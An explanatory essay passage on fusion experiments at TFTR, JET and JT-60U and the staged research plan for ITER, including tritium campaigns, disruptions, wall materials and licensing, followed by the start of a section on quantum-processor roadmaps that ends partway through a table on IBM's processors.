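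Supershots gave TFTR its D-T results but had little influence on ITER's design. Goldston, in *Magnetic confinement experiment*, reports that firing lithium pellets into the machine improved the wall further and allowed supershots across TFTR's full range of currents. By then the plasma's stability limited fusion power more than its confinement did. Meade took the physics behind supershots as a sign that a machine not much larger than TFTR or JET might ignite. ITER's planners stayed with H-mode for good reason, since supershots depend on ions much hotter than electrons.

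### Three machines at once

TFTR and JET were the only large tokamaks of the 1980s that could use tritium. Japan's JT-60, which started in 1985, ran without it. TFTR had a nearly circular plasma, while JET's designers chose a D-shaped cross-section, taller than it was wide, and made their machine considerably larger than TFTR. They also planned for remote-controlled maintenance, because D-T operation would make the inside too radioactive for people to enter.

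JET's designers made these choices with little evidence about heating. *The JET Project* reports that successful beam and radio heating at the time used about 100 kilowatts, while JET's specification called for 15 megawatts of beam heating. According to *40 years of JET operations* (Rimini, 2025), the machine eventually had 34 megawatts of beam heating, and its diagnostic systems increased from about 30 to about 90.

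The D shape turned out to suit H-mode, which was not discovered until 1982. H-mode works best when the magnetic field has an X-point, a place above or below the plasma where the field running the short way around the ring vanishes. Field lines outside the plasma then carry escaping heat and particles to separate plates, in an arrangement called a divertor. JET's designers had not planned for X-point operation, but the vessel had room for it without losing much plasma volume. In 1986, with carbon plates attached at the top and bottom, JET became the first large tokamak to show H-mode confinement.

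After a second or two, the plates overheated and released a large amount of carbon, which the operators called a carbon bloom. In 1991, Rebut, Watkins and colleagues named the control of density and impurities as the main obstacle to better performance in JET in *A program toward a fusion reactor*. Engineers rebuilt the lower part of the vessel from 1992 to 1994 and tried three pumped divertors over the rest of the decade, each more enclosed than the last. They expected a more enclosed divertor to remove gas more easily and keep the core cleaner. Gas removal improved, but the core stayed as impure as before, partly because the second divertor's hotter carbon tiles eroded faster.

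A tall plasma is also harder to hold in place. In 1983 and 1984 JET's operators found that they could lose control of the plasma's vertical position while it still carried all its current and heat. One such event, at a modest current, pushed on the vessel with a force of about 250 tonnes, and seismometers detected it about ten miles away. Engineers calculated that the same event at 4.8 million amperes would exert more than 800 tonnes and could cause irreparable damage. Rimini notes that the theories of the time did not always predict these risks adequately. Because the event happened well below full current, the engineers were able to install stronger supports and a better control system before going to higher currents.

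Running several machines in parallel helped physicists tell general properties of tokamaks from quirks of a single machine. Goldston compares JET, JT-60U (the upgraded JT-60) and DIII-D, which differed in size, shape and walls. In all three, brief H-mode plasmas without edge bursts reached a triple product about 2.5 times that of plasmas with regular bursts, but nobody had sustained the burst-free plasmas. A planner who relied on the record pulses would have overestimated the triple product of a long-running machine by the same factor.

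Conflicting results from the machines were as useful as matching ones. TFTR's best D-T plasmas stored about 20% more energy than equivalent deuterium plasmas, which suggested that heavier fuel confined heat better. JET's 1997 D-T experiments tested the kind of H-mode planned for ITER and found no such benefit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the favourable effect of mass should therefore be removed from the projections for ITER. The forecast still held because JET's data also showed a stronger benefit from density, but that support is weaker now that Sips doubts whether confinement in ITER will rise with density at all.

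JT-60U had the highest calculated gain. Kishimoto reports an equivalent Q of 1.25 in deuterium, which is the gain the same plasma would have had with D-T fuel. Part of that conversion is well supported, since JET's team compared similar plasmas in both fuels and found the expected factor of 210 in fusion power. But JT-60U sustained the result only briefly, and deuterium experiments can't test how a large population of energetic helium nuclei would affect the plasma.

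### The D-T results

JET used tritium first, in November 1991. The team used only about 10% tritium and ran just two pulses, because they were about to rebuild the inside of the vessel and wanted to keep its radioactivity low. Each pulse peaked at 1.7 megawatts of fusion power.

TFTR began using a fuel of roughly equal parts deuterium and tritium in December 1993 and reached 10.7 megawatts of fusion power the following year. *Review of deuterium-tritium results from the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor* reports that beams supplied 39.5 megawatts of heating, so Q was 0.27. The fusion power was more than ten times the L-mode forecast. The most fusion energy TFTR produced in a single pulse was 7.6 megajoules, near the top of the range set in 1976. The energetic helium nuclei mostly behaved as theory predicted.

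In 1997 JET produced 16.1 megawatts of fusion power before a large burst at the plasma's edge ended the high-performance phase. Keilhacker gives a Q of 0.62, slightly below the 0.67 usually quoted, because he divides by the total power going in. Jean Jacquinot, one of JET's deputy directors at the time, says of that pulse in ITER's account that "we did it mainly to beat TFTR's 1994 results". He considers the important pulses that year to be the steadier ones, which made 4 megawatts for about 5 seconds, because they could be used to extrapolate to ITER. The best of these released 21.7 megajoules, at a Q of only about 0.2.

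JET's last two campaigns concentrated on sustained power. The machine released 59 megajoules in a single pulse in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023. Rimini reports that these campaigns held high performance for 15 to 20 energy confinement times, and that JET's copper magnets limited how long a pulse could last. She values the physicists' predictions as highly as the records. TFTR's builders had no comparable forecast in 1976, whereas JET's physicists spent several years before the 2021 campaign alternating between deuterium experiments and simulations to develop the plasmas they would run with tritium.

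The D-T campaigns also produced the first direct evidence of self-heating. JET's team varied the fuel from pure deuterium to almost pure tritium while keeping the beams at about 10.5 megawatts. The electrons were hottest at about 60% tritium, near the mixture that produced the most fusion. There, helium nuclei supplied 1.3 megawatts of heating, which raised the central electron temperature by about 1.3 keV. The change of fuel alone could not explain the rise, because confinement times were similar in pure deuterium and nearly pure tritium.

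Theorists had warned in the mid-1980s that fast helium nuclei could excite waves in the plasma and be thrown out by them, taking their heat with them. TFTR's physicists first imitated the effect with fast beam particles. In 1996 they saw helium nuclei excite the waves, but only just after they had switched off the beams, because beam particles damp the waves. JET's team saw no such waves in 1997. In 2021 they used TFTR's method, and new detectors recorded helium nuclei escaping while the waves were active. Neither machine could show whether the effect will be serious in ITER, because helium nuclei supplied at most about 12% of the heat in the core of TFTR, compared with about two thirds in an ITER plasma at a Q of 10.

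### A metal wall for ITER

TFTR's D-T campaign also revealed a problem that had been easy to ignore with deuterium plasmas. About 35% of the tritium injected into the vessel stayed there, according to Meade. Plasma erodes carbon tiles, and the carbon settles elsewhere in layers that trap the fuel. Trapped deuterium is a nuisance, but tritium is radioactive and scarce. TFTR's operators could have no more than 2 grams of releasable tritium in the vessel, so they had to clean it. One cleaning method, a discharge in a mixture of helium and oxygen, removed tritium much more slowly than laboratory tests had suggested.

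JET confirmed the problem in 1997. Kishimoto reports that about 17% of the tritium trapped in such layers could not be recovered, and calls this a serious issue for ITER. A machine that used far more tritium could reach its safety limit quickly and have to stop for cleaning.

JET started in 1983 with a bare wall of Inconel, a nickel alloy. Heavy metal atoms got into the plasma and radiated its energy away, because they keep some of their electrons even in the hot core. Between 1983 and 1988 engineers covered much of the wall with carbon, whose light atoms do less harm. But carbon traps tritium, and going back to metal to avoid this risked bringing back the energy losses.

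ITER's designers wanted beryllium, a light metal, in the main chamber and tungsten, which withstands great heat, in parts of the divertor. Between 2009 and 2011, engineers installed this combination in JET, the existing machine most similar to ITER, to find out whether it worked before ITER depended on it. They did almost all of the installation by remote handling.

JET's metal wall trapped much less fuel than carbon had in every type of plasma the team tried. ITER's planners had meant to start with some carbon components and replace them before using tritium. Partly because of JET's results, they decided to install metal from the beginning.

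The plasmas, however, got worse. Tungsten atoms entered the core, and operators had to add large amounts of gas to keep them out, which weakened H-mode. Unintended disruptions rose from about 3% of pulses to between 10 and 15%. Some of the increase came from inexperience with what was practically a new machine, but part of it persisted to the end. Disruptions also became more dangerous. In the old machine, carbon atoms had radiated away much of the plasma's energy and spread the heat over the wall. Without them, more of the heat landed in small areas and could melt the beryllium. The current also died away more slowly, which made runaway electrons less likely but prolonged the forces on the vessel.

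JET's operators spent much of the next decade on remedies:

- They triggered more frequent edge bursts with puffs of gas and pellets of frozen fuel, to keep the bursts under control and limit the build-up of tungsten.
- They heated the centre of the plasma with radio waves, which helped to keep tungsten from collecting there.
- They developed a plasma with a very hot edge, whose steep temperature gradient drove heavy atoms outward. Rimini expects this screening to be the main protection in ITER.
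- For disruptions, they introduced software that detected the warning signs and injected a large quantity of gas to spread the heat.

JET's energy records of 2021 and 2023 show that good performance is possible with a metal wall. But the first record came ten years after the wall was installed, and pure tritium made the erosion of tungsten worse again. If ITER had been the first large machine to try this wall, its operators would have had to learn how to run with it at much greater expense.

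### ITER before and after 1998

ITER's designers had finished their first design by 1998. Keilhacker describes JET as essentially a one-third scale model of that design, with a similar plasma shape and divertor. ITER's partners then objected to the price and asked for a machine costing about half as much. The designers aimed for a Q of 10 instead of ignition.

| Quantity | JET's record pulse | ITER, 1998 design | ITER under construction |
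|---|---|---|---|
| Major radius (metres) | 2.96 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Plasma current (millions of amperes) | 4.2 | 21 | 15 |
| Fusion power (megawatts) | 16.1 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Fusion gain, Q | 0.62 | ignition | 10 |

By Goldston's scaling, cutting the current from 21 to 15 million amperes reduces the triple product by about half, which is consistent with the lower goal. The cut also makes the step from JET smaller, but ITER must still exceed JET by a factor of 2.1 in radius, 3.6 in current, 16 in gain and 31 in fusion power. These ratios are small compared with TFTR's, but ITER also has to sustain its plasma for several minutes.

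In 1991 Rebut, then JET's director, and his colleagues called building a single large machine a high-risk strategy. They argued that a reactor needs progress in plasma physics, materials and engineering, which advance at different speeds, so one device that tries to cover everything will either fail somewhere or need a large and expensive margin in every component. They proposed at least two tokamaks and a separate facility for testing materials, built in different places at different times, and thought this possible without a significant increase in world funding. The ITER partners settled on one tokamak, so if it produces an odd result, no machine of similar size will be available to check it, as JET could check TFTR's results on the effect of heavier fuel.

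Density was one of the main worries about the 1998 design. Tokamaks have a density limit, usually estimated as the plasma current divided by the area of a circle with the plasma's minor radius. Goldston reported in the mid-1990s that no machine seemed able to keep H-mode confinement above about 80% of this limit, and called the result ominous for ITER. The best density for producing fusion power rises relative to the limit as a machine gets bigger or its field stronger, so the limit was less of a problem for small tokamaks. According to Keilhacker, the 1998 design needed 1.2 times the limit, while confinement in JET had already dropped to 80% of its expected value when the density reached 80% of the limit. The redesign eased the problem, but the density planned for today's ITER, 10.1 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre, is about 85% of its limit, still slightly beyond the range where confinement held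 up.

The divertor was another open problem. A multi-machine study reported by Kishimoto projected that each large edge burst in ITER would hit the divertor with more than five times the heat at which its surface starts to vaporise. Between bursts, operators can protect the divertor plates by making the plasma radiate away most of its power before that power reaches them. The modest-sized ASDEX Upgrade had radiated up to 90% of its power this way in H-mode. Goldston found it "somewhat disturbing" that the larger JET and JT-60U had not yet combined such strong radiation with good confinement.

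Work on ITER's site began in 2007, before JET had tested the metal wall and more than a decade before it tested ITER's planned defence against disruptions, frozen pellets that shatter on their way into the plasma. JET received an injector for them in 2018 and 2019. Rimini reports that early injection with enough deuterium can prevent runaway electrons while reducing the heat and forces of a disruption. Once a runaway beam had formed, pellets of heavier atoms could not suppress it without putting damaging heat loads on the wall. To the team's surprise, pure deuterium ended such beams harmlessly, apparently because an instability scattered the electrons and the clean plasma left behind did not produce new ones. It is still unknown whether this will work at ITER's much higher current.

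## Raising power in steps within one machine, with measurements at each step

TFTR ran on hydrogen and deuterium for almost eleven years, from December 1982 until its operators first added tritium to the plasma in November 1993 (Meade). Over the following year, they raised the fusion power in steps to 10.7 megawatts without changing the machine's size. *Achieving 10MW Fusion Power in TFTR* (Bell, 2014) shows how they chose each step and what they did when one went wrong.

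### TFTR's tritium campaign

Physicists at Princeton drew up the detailed plan in 1991, encouraged by the supershots. The plan allowed 5 grams of tritium on site and 10²¹ neutrons a year. They had only long-handled tools for maintenance inside the radioactive vessel, so a serious failure there could have ended the experiment. The preparations cost about $95 million in 2014 prices. Engineers rebuilt the ventilation, checked whether critical systems could withstand earthquakes, and trained and certified tritium handlers.

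The team also used measurements from recent deuterium supershots to forecast the effect of tritium. They replaced half the deuterium with tritium in a computer model and found that fusion power should rise by a factor of about 162. With 30 megawatts of beam heating, they estimated an even chance of reaching 7 megawatts. For the first day they chose a target of 5 megawatts, which Bell describes as easy to explain to the media "but not a pushover either".

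In June 1993 the US Department of Energy, which paid for TFTR, spent five days on an operational readiness review, followed by a second evaluation of that review. The laboratory had to pause at this point because it needed approval before it could run with tritium. In July the operators rehearsed the main high-power experiment in deuterium. The rehearsals revealed many technical faults and exhausted the technicians, and the laboratory took August off.

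In early September, after three safety-related incidents, which Bell calls a "close call", the staff stood down unexpectedly for almost a week to examine their working practices. The readiness review had ended only about ten weeks earlier and had not prevented them. When work resumed in October, managers watched operations more closely and insisted more firmly on written procedures.

The first tritium shots, from 12 November, used deuterium containing about 2% tritium. Because the fusion rate depends on the product of the two fuels' densities, this mixture produces about 8% as much D-T power as a 50:50 mixture at the same total density and temperature. That was enough to calibrate the instruments and track how a puff of tritium spread through the plasma, while exposing the machine to little radiation. The operators ran 71 of these shots in ten days, and all systems worked well.

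Full tritium operation began slowly on 9 December. A technical problem cost three hours, a conditioning shot ended in a disruption, and the team then stopped again to repair a neutron detector. At 4:47 p.m. they fired pure tritium from one of the machine's twelve beam sources and produced about 0.8 megawatts. This shot was part of an experiment to check the detectors of escaping helium nuclei. The high-power series started at about 9 p.m. with four deuterium shots to confirm that the plasma was behaving as usual.

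| Day | Sources firing tritium | Sources firing deuterium | Beam heating (megawatts) | Fusion power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | the rest of those in use | 28 | 1.8 |
| First | 4 | 5 | 24.3 | 3.9 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 29.2 | 5.5 |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 29.6 | 6.2 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 22.5 | 2.2 |

The 3.9-megawatt shot, at 11:07 p.m., left the team short of its target. They kept to the plan and used the last shot of the day for a deuterium-only comparison. The next day they passed 5 megawatts with the fifth tritium source, completing everything the plan required. After what Bell calls a serious discussion in the control room, they went on to seven tritium sources and reached 6.2 megawatts. The forecast of an even chance at 7 megawatts had been slightly optimistic.

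Adding an eighth tritium source and running no deuterium beams cut the fusion power by almost two thirds, partly because the heating was weaker. In TFTR, fusion power rose with the square of the plasma's stored energy, and in supershots the stored energy was roughly proportional to the heating power. The drop in heating from 29.6 to 22.5 megawatts would therefore by itself have reduced the fusion power from 6.2 megawatts to about 3.6. The rest of the drop came from the change in fuel mixture. If the previous shot had a nearly even mixture of deuterium and tritium, the remaining drop corresponds to a plasma of roughly 80% tritium.

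The best setting was hard to calculate beforehand because the carbon walls kept releasing deuterium left over from years of operation, so the beams had to supply more tritium than deuterium. Raising the number of tritium sources gradually let the team find the peak and recognise that they had gone past it. If they had started with all-tritium beams, they would have measured 2.2 megawatts with nothing to compare it to.

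### The disruption at 9.3 megawatts

The team spent the early months of 1994 on other D-T experiments, then tried to reach the 10 megawatts they had promised their sponsor. One beam source had failed, so in May they relied on improving the plasma's confinement. They knew this raised the risk of a major disruption, because a plasma that holds its heat better reaches a higher pressure, and above a certain pressure it becomes unstable. On 27 May, with 34 megawatts of heating, confinement was better than expected. The plasma produced 9.3 megawatts and then disrupted with more than 6 megajoules of stored energy.

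The disruption degraded the carbon surface that supershots depended on, and operators needed several days to restore it. Two longer interruptions that summer had other causes. In June engineers found a fault in all twelve beam sources, which were by then contaminated with tritium, and rebuilt them in 13 days in July. On 7 September, while the team was conditioning a radio-wave heating antenna, fast ions escaped from the plasma and melted welds on a port, opening a large vacuum leak. Workers repaired it by hand, fitting a sealed cuff around the damaged section, and their radiation exposure stayed well within the limits. Operation resumed on 12 October.

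For the next attempt the team wanted more distance from the pressure limit. The highest energy a tokamak plasma can store is proportional to its current multiplied by the magnetic field *B*. The current is itself limited to a value proportional to *B*/*q*, where *q*, the safety factor, describes how gently the field lines twist and must not fall too low. The maximum stored energy therefore varies as *B*²/*q*, and the maximum fusion power, which goes as its square, as

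*B*⁴ / *q*²

Increasing the field from its rated 5.1 tesla to 5.6 raises this ceiling by 45%. It also strains the coils, and TFTR's coils had a history of water leaks and loose bolts. At the final design review in July, engineers found no reason to forbid operation at up to 6 tesla. Opinions differed strongly on whether this was wise, and Bell notes that there were "unknown unknowns", but management approved it.

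Jim Strachan, who led the fusion power experiments, opposed another attempt unless the beams could deliver substantially more than the 34 megawatts they had delivered in May. The operators raised the power over ten days, with several disruptions. They reached 8 megawatts of fusion power on 31 October, 9.2 without a disruption on 1 November, and a record 10.7 on 2 November, with 39.5 megawatts of heating. Fusion gain was about 0.27 in both May and November, so the extra fusion power came from stronger heating. The stronger magnetic field allowed the plasma to hold the extra pressure.

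### Instruments for protection, control and understanding

A tokamak instrument that is good for one job can be useless for another. Protection instruments must detect danger and trigger a response in time, so speed and reliability matter more than precision. Control instruments supply the measurements used to continuously adjust the plasma's position, density or heating. Instruments used to understand a result must record fine detail in space and time, but physicists can analyse the data days later.

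Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases one neutron, so counts from TFTR's neutron detectors gave the fusion power and showed how much of its annual neutron allowance the machine had used. Before the campaign, physicists had calibrated the detectors by placing a neutron source inside the vessel. Ten detectors looking along narrow channels showed where in the plasma the reactions took place, and therefore where the energetic helium nuclei formed. Different neutron instruments agreed well as the neutron rate varied by a factor of more than 100,000, which made the announced fusion power credible.

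Physicists needed several more instruments to follow the helium nuclei after they formed. Meade describes four detectors inside the vessel that caught nuclei escaping at high energy. To measure those that stayed, physicists fired a lithium pellet into the plasma. Some helium nuclei picked up two electrons in the cloud around the pellet, became neutral and flew out across the magnetic field to an analyser. This method covered energies from 1 to 3.6 million electronvolts. Another instrument covered 0.1 to 0.6 million electronvolts by recording helium nuclei that had taken an electron from the beams.

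The team had most of this equipment ready before the first high-power shots, though some of it could be calibrated only with the neutrons and helium nuclei from real D-T reactions. In the first two days, its measurements showed that the rate at which helium nuclei escaped did not rise strongly with fusion power and that fluctuations at the frequencies of the predicted helium-driven waves did not increase. Without those readings, the operators would have raised the power further with no direct evidence about the helium nuclei, the one ingredient that deuterium experiments could not supply.

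Physicists used deuterium-only shots to identify which changes came from the new fuel. The core's electrons were hotter with tritium, but this had more than one possible cause, because the ions also lost heat only about half as fast in D-T plasmas. Physicists calculated that heating by helium nuclei accounted for about half of the electrons' temperature rise. A later comparison of six D-T plasmas with 17 deuterium ones agreed with the predicted heating. But helium nuclei supplied only about 15% of the electrons' heat in those D-T plasmas, and Bell thinks a definitive demonstration of this heating will have to wait for ITER.

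The turbulence measurements helped explain the supershots, which the fitted formula could not explain. In the early 1990s physicists recorded the light the heating beams gave off as they crossed the plasma and used its flicker to measure small ripples in density. The eddies were stretched outward from the core and were larger than the ions' orbits. The ion temperature fluctuated two to three times as strongly as the density. These findings matched simulations of turbulence driven by the ion temperature gradient.

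TFTR's operators could also test the effect of sheared flow by choosing beams that pushed the plasma around the ring or left it nearly still. More shear reduced both the turbulence and the heat loss. In 1995 the team found a more extreme case in two plasmas that had the same current, field and internal current profile but slightly different beam power. In the plasma with more power, the ions' heat conduction in the inner region suddenly dropped to less than 1% of its earlier value, although the formula alone would have predicted two nearly identical plasmas. A new instrument measured the plasma's flow at the transition, and later experiments confirmed that turbulence died away once the flow tore eddies apart faster than they could grow.

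High power can also interfere with the instruments. At 1.8 megawatts, neutrons caused static in the television pictures from TFTR's test cell and distorted the sound from its microphones. A single 500-megawatt pulse lasting 300 seconds in ITER would release 150 gigajoules, a hundred times the fusion energy TFTR produced in more than three years with tritium.

### ITER's research operation without tritium

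Under the plan that ITER adopted in 2024, operators build up to these pulses in a long series of steps. According to *The ITER project progress*, by ITER's chief scientist, Becoulet (2025), research starts in 2034, the magnets and plasma reach full magnetic energy in 2036, and D-T operation begins in 2039. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan*, by Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, describes what happens in between.

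During the first 18 months, commissioning engineers have to show that the vessel holds a good enough vacuum and that the superconducting magnets can support full-current plasmas. The first research phase then lasts 27 months. Its temporary tungsten wall has no water cooling, so a runaway beam that melts a panel cannot cause a water leak. The divertor is already water-cooled, so the operators have to keep disrupting plasmas away from it. They plan to push such a plasma upward with coils inside the vessel. The coils must be switched on at least 10 milliseconds before the plasma's current starts to collapse, so the protective instruments have to be fast enough to allow this.

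The operators begin with ordinary hydrogen at half the final magnetic field and raise the current to 3.5 and then 7.5 million amperes. Next they double the field to 5.3 tesla in one step. They avoid smaller steps because the main microwave heating would not reach the centre of the plasma properly at intermediate fields, and central heating helps stop tungsten from building up. The main forces in a disruption are proportional to current times field, so 7.5 million amperes at 5.3 tesla already exposes the vessel's components to half the maximum force. At this stage, people can still enter the vessel to repair any damage.

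The team then runs deuterium plasmas for about six months. It first develops H-mode at 5 million amperes or less, where it does not expect bursts at the plasma edge to melt the divertor, and moves to 7.5 million only after showing that it can control the bursts. Deuterium plasmas produce some neutrons, so this work must finish about a year before crews enter the vessel to change the wall. The team spends that year on hydrogen again, raising the current from 7.5 to 15 million amperes in steps of 2.5 million. It retunes the control and protection systems at each step because vertical control gets harder and runaway electrons become more likely as the current rises.

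Yoon and colleagues also identify the disruption risks that the first phase cannot resolve. A full-current hydrogen plasma will hold about 60 megajoules of heat, compared with 350 in a deuterium-tritium plasma, so the operators can only partly test their defence against its sudden release. Hydrogen plasmas also lack two sources of runaway electrons: tritium decay and gamma rays from vessel walls that neutrons have made radioactive.

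### From trace tritium to a gain of 10

The first phase ends at the pause before crews change the wall. They then install the water-cooled panels and most of the remaining equipment, and engineers spend another ten months on commissioning. The first D-T phase has five campaigns. According to *The new ITER Baseline research plan and long-pulse/steady-state operations in ITER* (Kim, 2024), each campaign takes 16 months, including about 30% for contingencies, with eight-month shutdowns between campaigns.

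In the first campaign, the operators repeat earlier plasmas with the new equipment and then add tritium to ordinary hydrogen. The two hardly fuse, so the team can study runaway electrons from tritium decay while producing few neutrons. They raise the current and the share of tritium separately. Gamma rays will not yet produce runaway electrons, because they appear only after deuterium-tritium operation has made the vessel radioactive.

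The second campaign, like TFTR's, starts with a few per cent of tritium in deuterium and later uses about 50%. Its target is more than 100 megawatts of fusion power for 50 seconds at 10 million amperes. The physicists use the results to correct their computer models, then predict which settings should give a Q of 10 and how a matching deuterium plasma should behave at those settings. In the third campaign they run the deuterium plasma first and add tritium if it behaves as predicted. Otherwise they revise the models, make a new prediction and test that in deuterium too.

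TFTR's deuterium shots had served mainly to check conditions and interpret tritium results. At ITER, the results of a deuterium shot can also stop the move to the next step. However, a deuterium plasma has almost none of the self-heating expected at a Q of 10, so evidence about self-heating has to come from the earlier, lower-power D-T plasmas.

Pulse length also increases in stages. The target for the third campaign is 50 seconds at a Q of 10, because simulations suggest that helium in the core needs about that long to reach a steady level. The electric current inside the plasma takes hundreds of seconds to settle into its final pattern and may set off instabilities on the way. The planners expect their first attempt at a longer pulse to fail, and have set 300 seconds as the target for the fourth campaign.

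### The neutron limit and the French regulator

ITER is in France, so the French nuclear regulator has to accept its safety case, which the 2024 plan divides in two. For the first D-T phase, ITER asks for approval to produce about 3.5 × 10²⁵ neutrons in total, roughly 1% of the 3 × 10²⁷ in the machine's end-of-life specification. Kim equates this to about 580 pulses of 500 megawatts lasting 300 seconds. The planners treat the accumulated total, which they call the neutron fluence, as a budget, so operators develop plasmas in deuterium where they can and stop D-T pulses that underperform.

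The limit applies to the total, so the fusion power can still reach its full 500 megawatts. The vessel is therefore exposed to neutrons at full intensity early on, while the long-lived radioactivity that builds up in its walls stays far below the final level. If engineers have misjudged that build-up, they can find out while the error is small and correct the calculations that the second case depends on.

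The regulator must be satisfied on several matters before the second phase. Kim lists the evidence that operators will gather from the first plasmas onward:

- the loads from disruptions and runaway electrons
- the amount and kind of dust that the plasma erodes from the walls
- how much fuel stays in the vessel and how well operators can remove it
- whether measured radiation matches the calculated maps
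- corrosion products in the cooling water

The plan sets no numerical pass mark for most of these items, though Kim gives a goal of about 80% for removing tritium from boron layers on the wall. A pause point is stronger when its threshold is fixed before the results come in, so the strength of these pause points depends largely on what the regulator and ITER agree in the detailed licence.

### Installing ITER's instruments by phase

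ITER's instruments will also arrive in stages. The first set covers basic operation up to 15 million amperes. Its measurements include magnetic measurements, density, temperature, radiated power and heat on the walls, with some duplication in case instruments fail. The set also has instruments for disruptions and for the safety evidence. A nearly complete set follows for the first D-T phase, and the full set for the second.

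Several of these instruments still need development. *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities* (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) lists the open problems and the phase that needs each solution. The table gives five of these problems, grouped here by their main use.

| Measurement | Main use | Open problem | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall temperature from infrared cameras | Protection | Metal walls reflect heat radiation and can give false readings | First research phase |
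| Tritium held in boron layers in the divertor | Protection and licensing | Nobody has shown that laser heating gives a reliable amount in a tungsten machine | Tests in the first research phase, use with D-T |
| Ratio of deuterium to tritium from neutron energies | Control | The spectrometer needs a demonstration on a machine with enough D-T neutrons | D-T phases |
| Energetic helium nuclei from gamma rays | Understanding | The method was designed for a plasma containing beryllium | First D-T phase |
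| X-rays and far-ultraviolet light | Control and understanding | Compact detectors must survive long exposure to radiation | Second D-T phase |

The gamma-ray problem arose when ITER's planners improved the design by replacing beryllium with tungsten as the wall material. Beryllium atoms in the plasma would have emitted gamma rays when energetic helium nuclei struck them. Physicists now have to find out whether small amounts of boron or neon can do the same without spoiling the plasma. If neither can, ITER may reach strong self-heating with one fewer way to observe the helium nuclei that produce it.

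### Why ITER gave up its early first plasma

ITER's previous plan, from 2016, had a much earlier milestone. Becoulet says the plan was designed to reach first plasma, "any symbolic plasma experiment", as quickly as possible.

| | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | End of 2025: brief test at 100,000 amperes | 2034: start of 27 months of research |
| What follows | More assembly inside the vessel | Permanent wall and further equipment |
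| Full current or magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of D-T operation | 2035 | 2039 |

A current of 100,000 amperes is 1/150 of ITER's full 15 million. At the same magnetic field, the main disruption forces would also have been 150 times smaller, and operators could have learned almost nothing about runaway beams, H-mode or heat on the walls. Crews would then have gone back into the vessel for years of further assembly. A plasma on the planned date would have been a useful test of whether the vacuum, magnets and power supplies worked together at a low level, but it would have left most of the machine's dangerous behaviour untested.

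The 2024 plan delays the first plasma until the machine is complete enough to run at full current. Testing more parts together for the first time may add risk, but engineers will do it while losing the wall would cost little and people can still enter the vessel. The plan also extends the interval between full magnetic energy and D-T operation from two years to three. Becoulet calls the new sequence less risky for these reasons, and his reasoning is sound, although he speaks for the project that chose it.

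The change was also partly forced. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, said in 2023 that the project would have missed the 2025 date even without its recent manufacturing faults, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. More components arrived during the delay, which made a more complete first machine possible. Becoulet attributes the delay to late deliveries, quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the delay's extra cost at about €5 billion.

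A milestone that is easy to announce can still be a useful step. The TFTR team had promised its sponsor 10 megawatts of fusion power, but raising the power also produced more helium nuclei, and the team had instruments ready to study them. ITER's 100,000-ampere plasma would have provided much less information, and preparing for it would have fixed the order of assembly for years.

### Tests and assembly by late 2026

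The new plan schedules some tests before assembly. In 2026 ITER began cooling individual magnet coils to 4 degrees above absolute zero in a separate facility. According to *«Искусственное солнце» всё ближе к запуску* (2026), engineers ran the first coil at 10,000 amperes to check its joints and the system that detects a quench, a sudden loss of superconductivity that heats the winding. They ran the second at 34,000 amperes, half its working current, and it deformed under the magnetic forces as the models had predicted. Because the forces within a coil increase with the square of its current, they reached only about a quarter of their full value in this test.

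Engineers plan to start cooling a spare coil in April 2027 and later heat parts of it to cause a quench. The seven modules installed by November 2026 contain two coils each, so at least 12 of the machine's 18 main coils went in without a cold test in this facility. The results can still improve the protection system and the operators' skills, but they come too late to screen most of the coils for faults.

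ITER had to remove its first module for repair because it discovered defects late. Crews lowered the module into the pit in May 2022 and took it out 14 months later, according to ITER's *A “record performance” brings assembly back on track*. The edges to be welded to neighbouring sections were out of shape, and corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that workers finished correcting the edges in 2026, after three years, and also replaced the pipes.

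Assembly has since gone faster. On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews installed the seventh of nine modules, the first that had to fit between two already in place. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that the load weighed almost 1,400 tonnes and could swing by 10 to 15 millimetres, while the smallest gap to a neighbouring module was 48 millimetres. Operators tracked it with sensors and cameras and repeatedly stopped the cranes to let the swinging die down, so lowering it 30 metres took four hours. The project is about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, and the last two modules are due by the second quarter of 2027. Crews then have to weld all nine into one vessel and fit the equipment inside it before commissioning can begin.

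## Quantum roadmaps: processors built to test one unknown at a time

ITER's builders have to settle every open question with one machine. Quantum processors are much smaller, so a company can make a new one every year or two and give each a narrower purpose. Companies publish roadmaps with a date and a target for each processor.

Early roadmaps mostly listed numbers of qubits. But extra qubits make a logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below the error-correction threshold. Without error correction, a circuit of 7,500 two-qubit operations, each 99.9% accurate, contains 7.5 errors on average, and only about one run in 1,800 has none. IBM (2026) reports accurate results from circuits of this length on its 120-qubit Nighthawk processor, which returns up to 100,000 samples a second, so users can correct for errors statistically over many runs. At the same accuracy, a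 circuit of 100 million operations would contain about 100,000 errors, and practically no run would be free of them.

An error-correcting code running below its threshold still only stores information. To compute with it, engineers have to connect the qubits in the pattern the code needs, operate on the encoded information, move it between chips and keep all the chips cold. They also need a decoder, software that works out from the measurements which errors have occurred, fast enough to keep pace with the processor. Any of these can fail no matter how many qubits the chip has.

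### IBM's sequence from Loon to Starling

IBM (2025) laid out a sequence of four processors ending in Starling, which should run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. The plan depends on quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, a family of error-correcting codes that IBM says need about 90% fewer physical qubits than other leading codes. However, qLDPC codes need connections between qubits that are far apart on the chip, whereas the surface code needs only connections between neighbours.

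| Processor | Due | What IBM wants to find out | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon | 2025 | Whether one chip can carry the long-range connections | Delivered |
| Kookaburra | 2026 | Whether memory and logic work together in one module | Unconfirmed |
| Cockatoo | 2027 | Whether two modules can share quantum information | Not due; IBM has tested the links on other chips |
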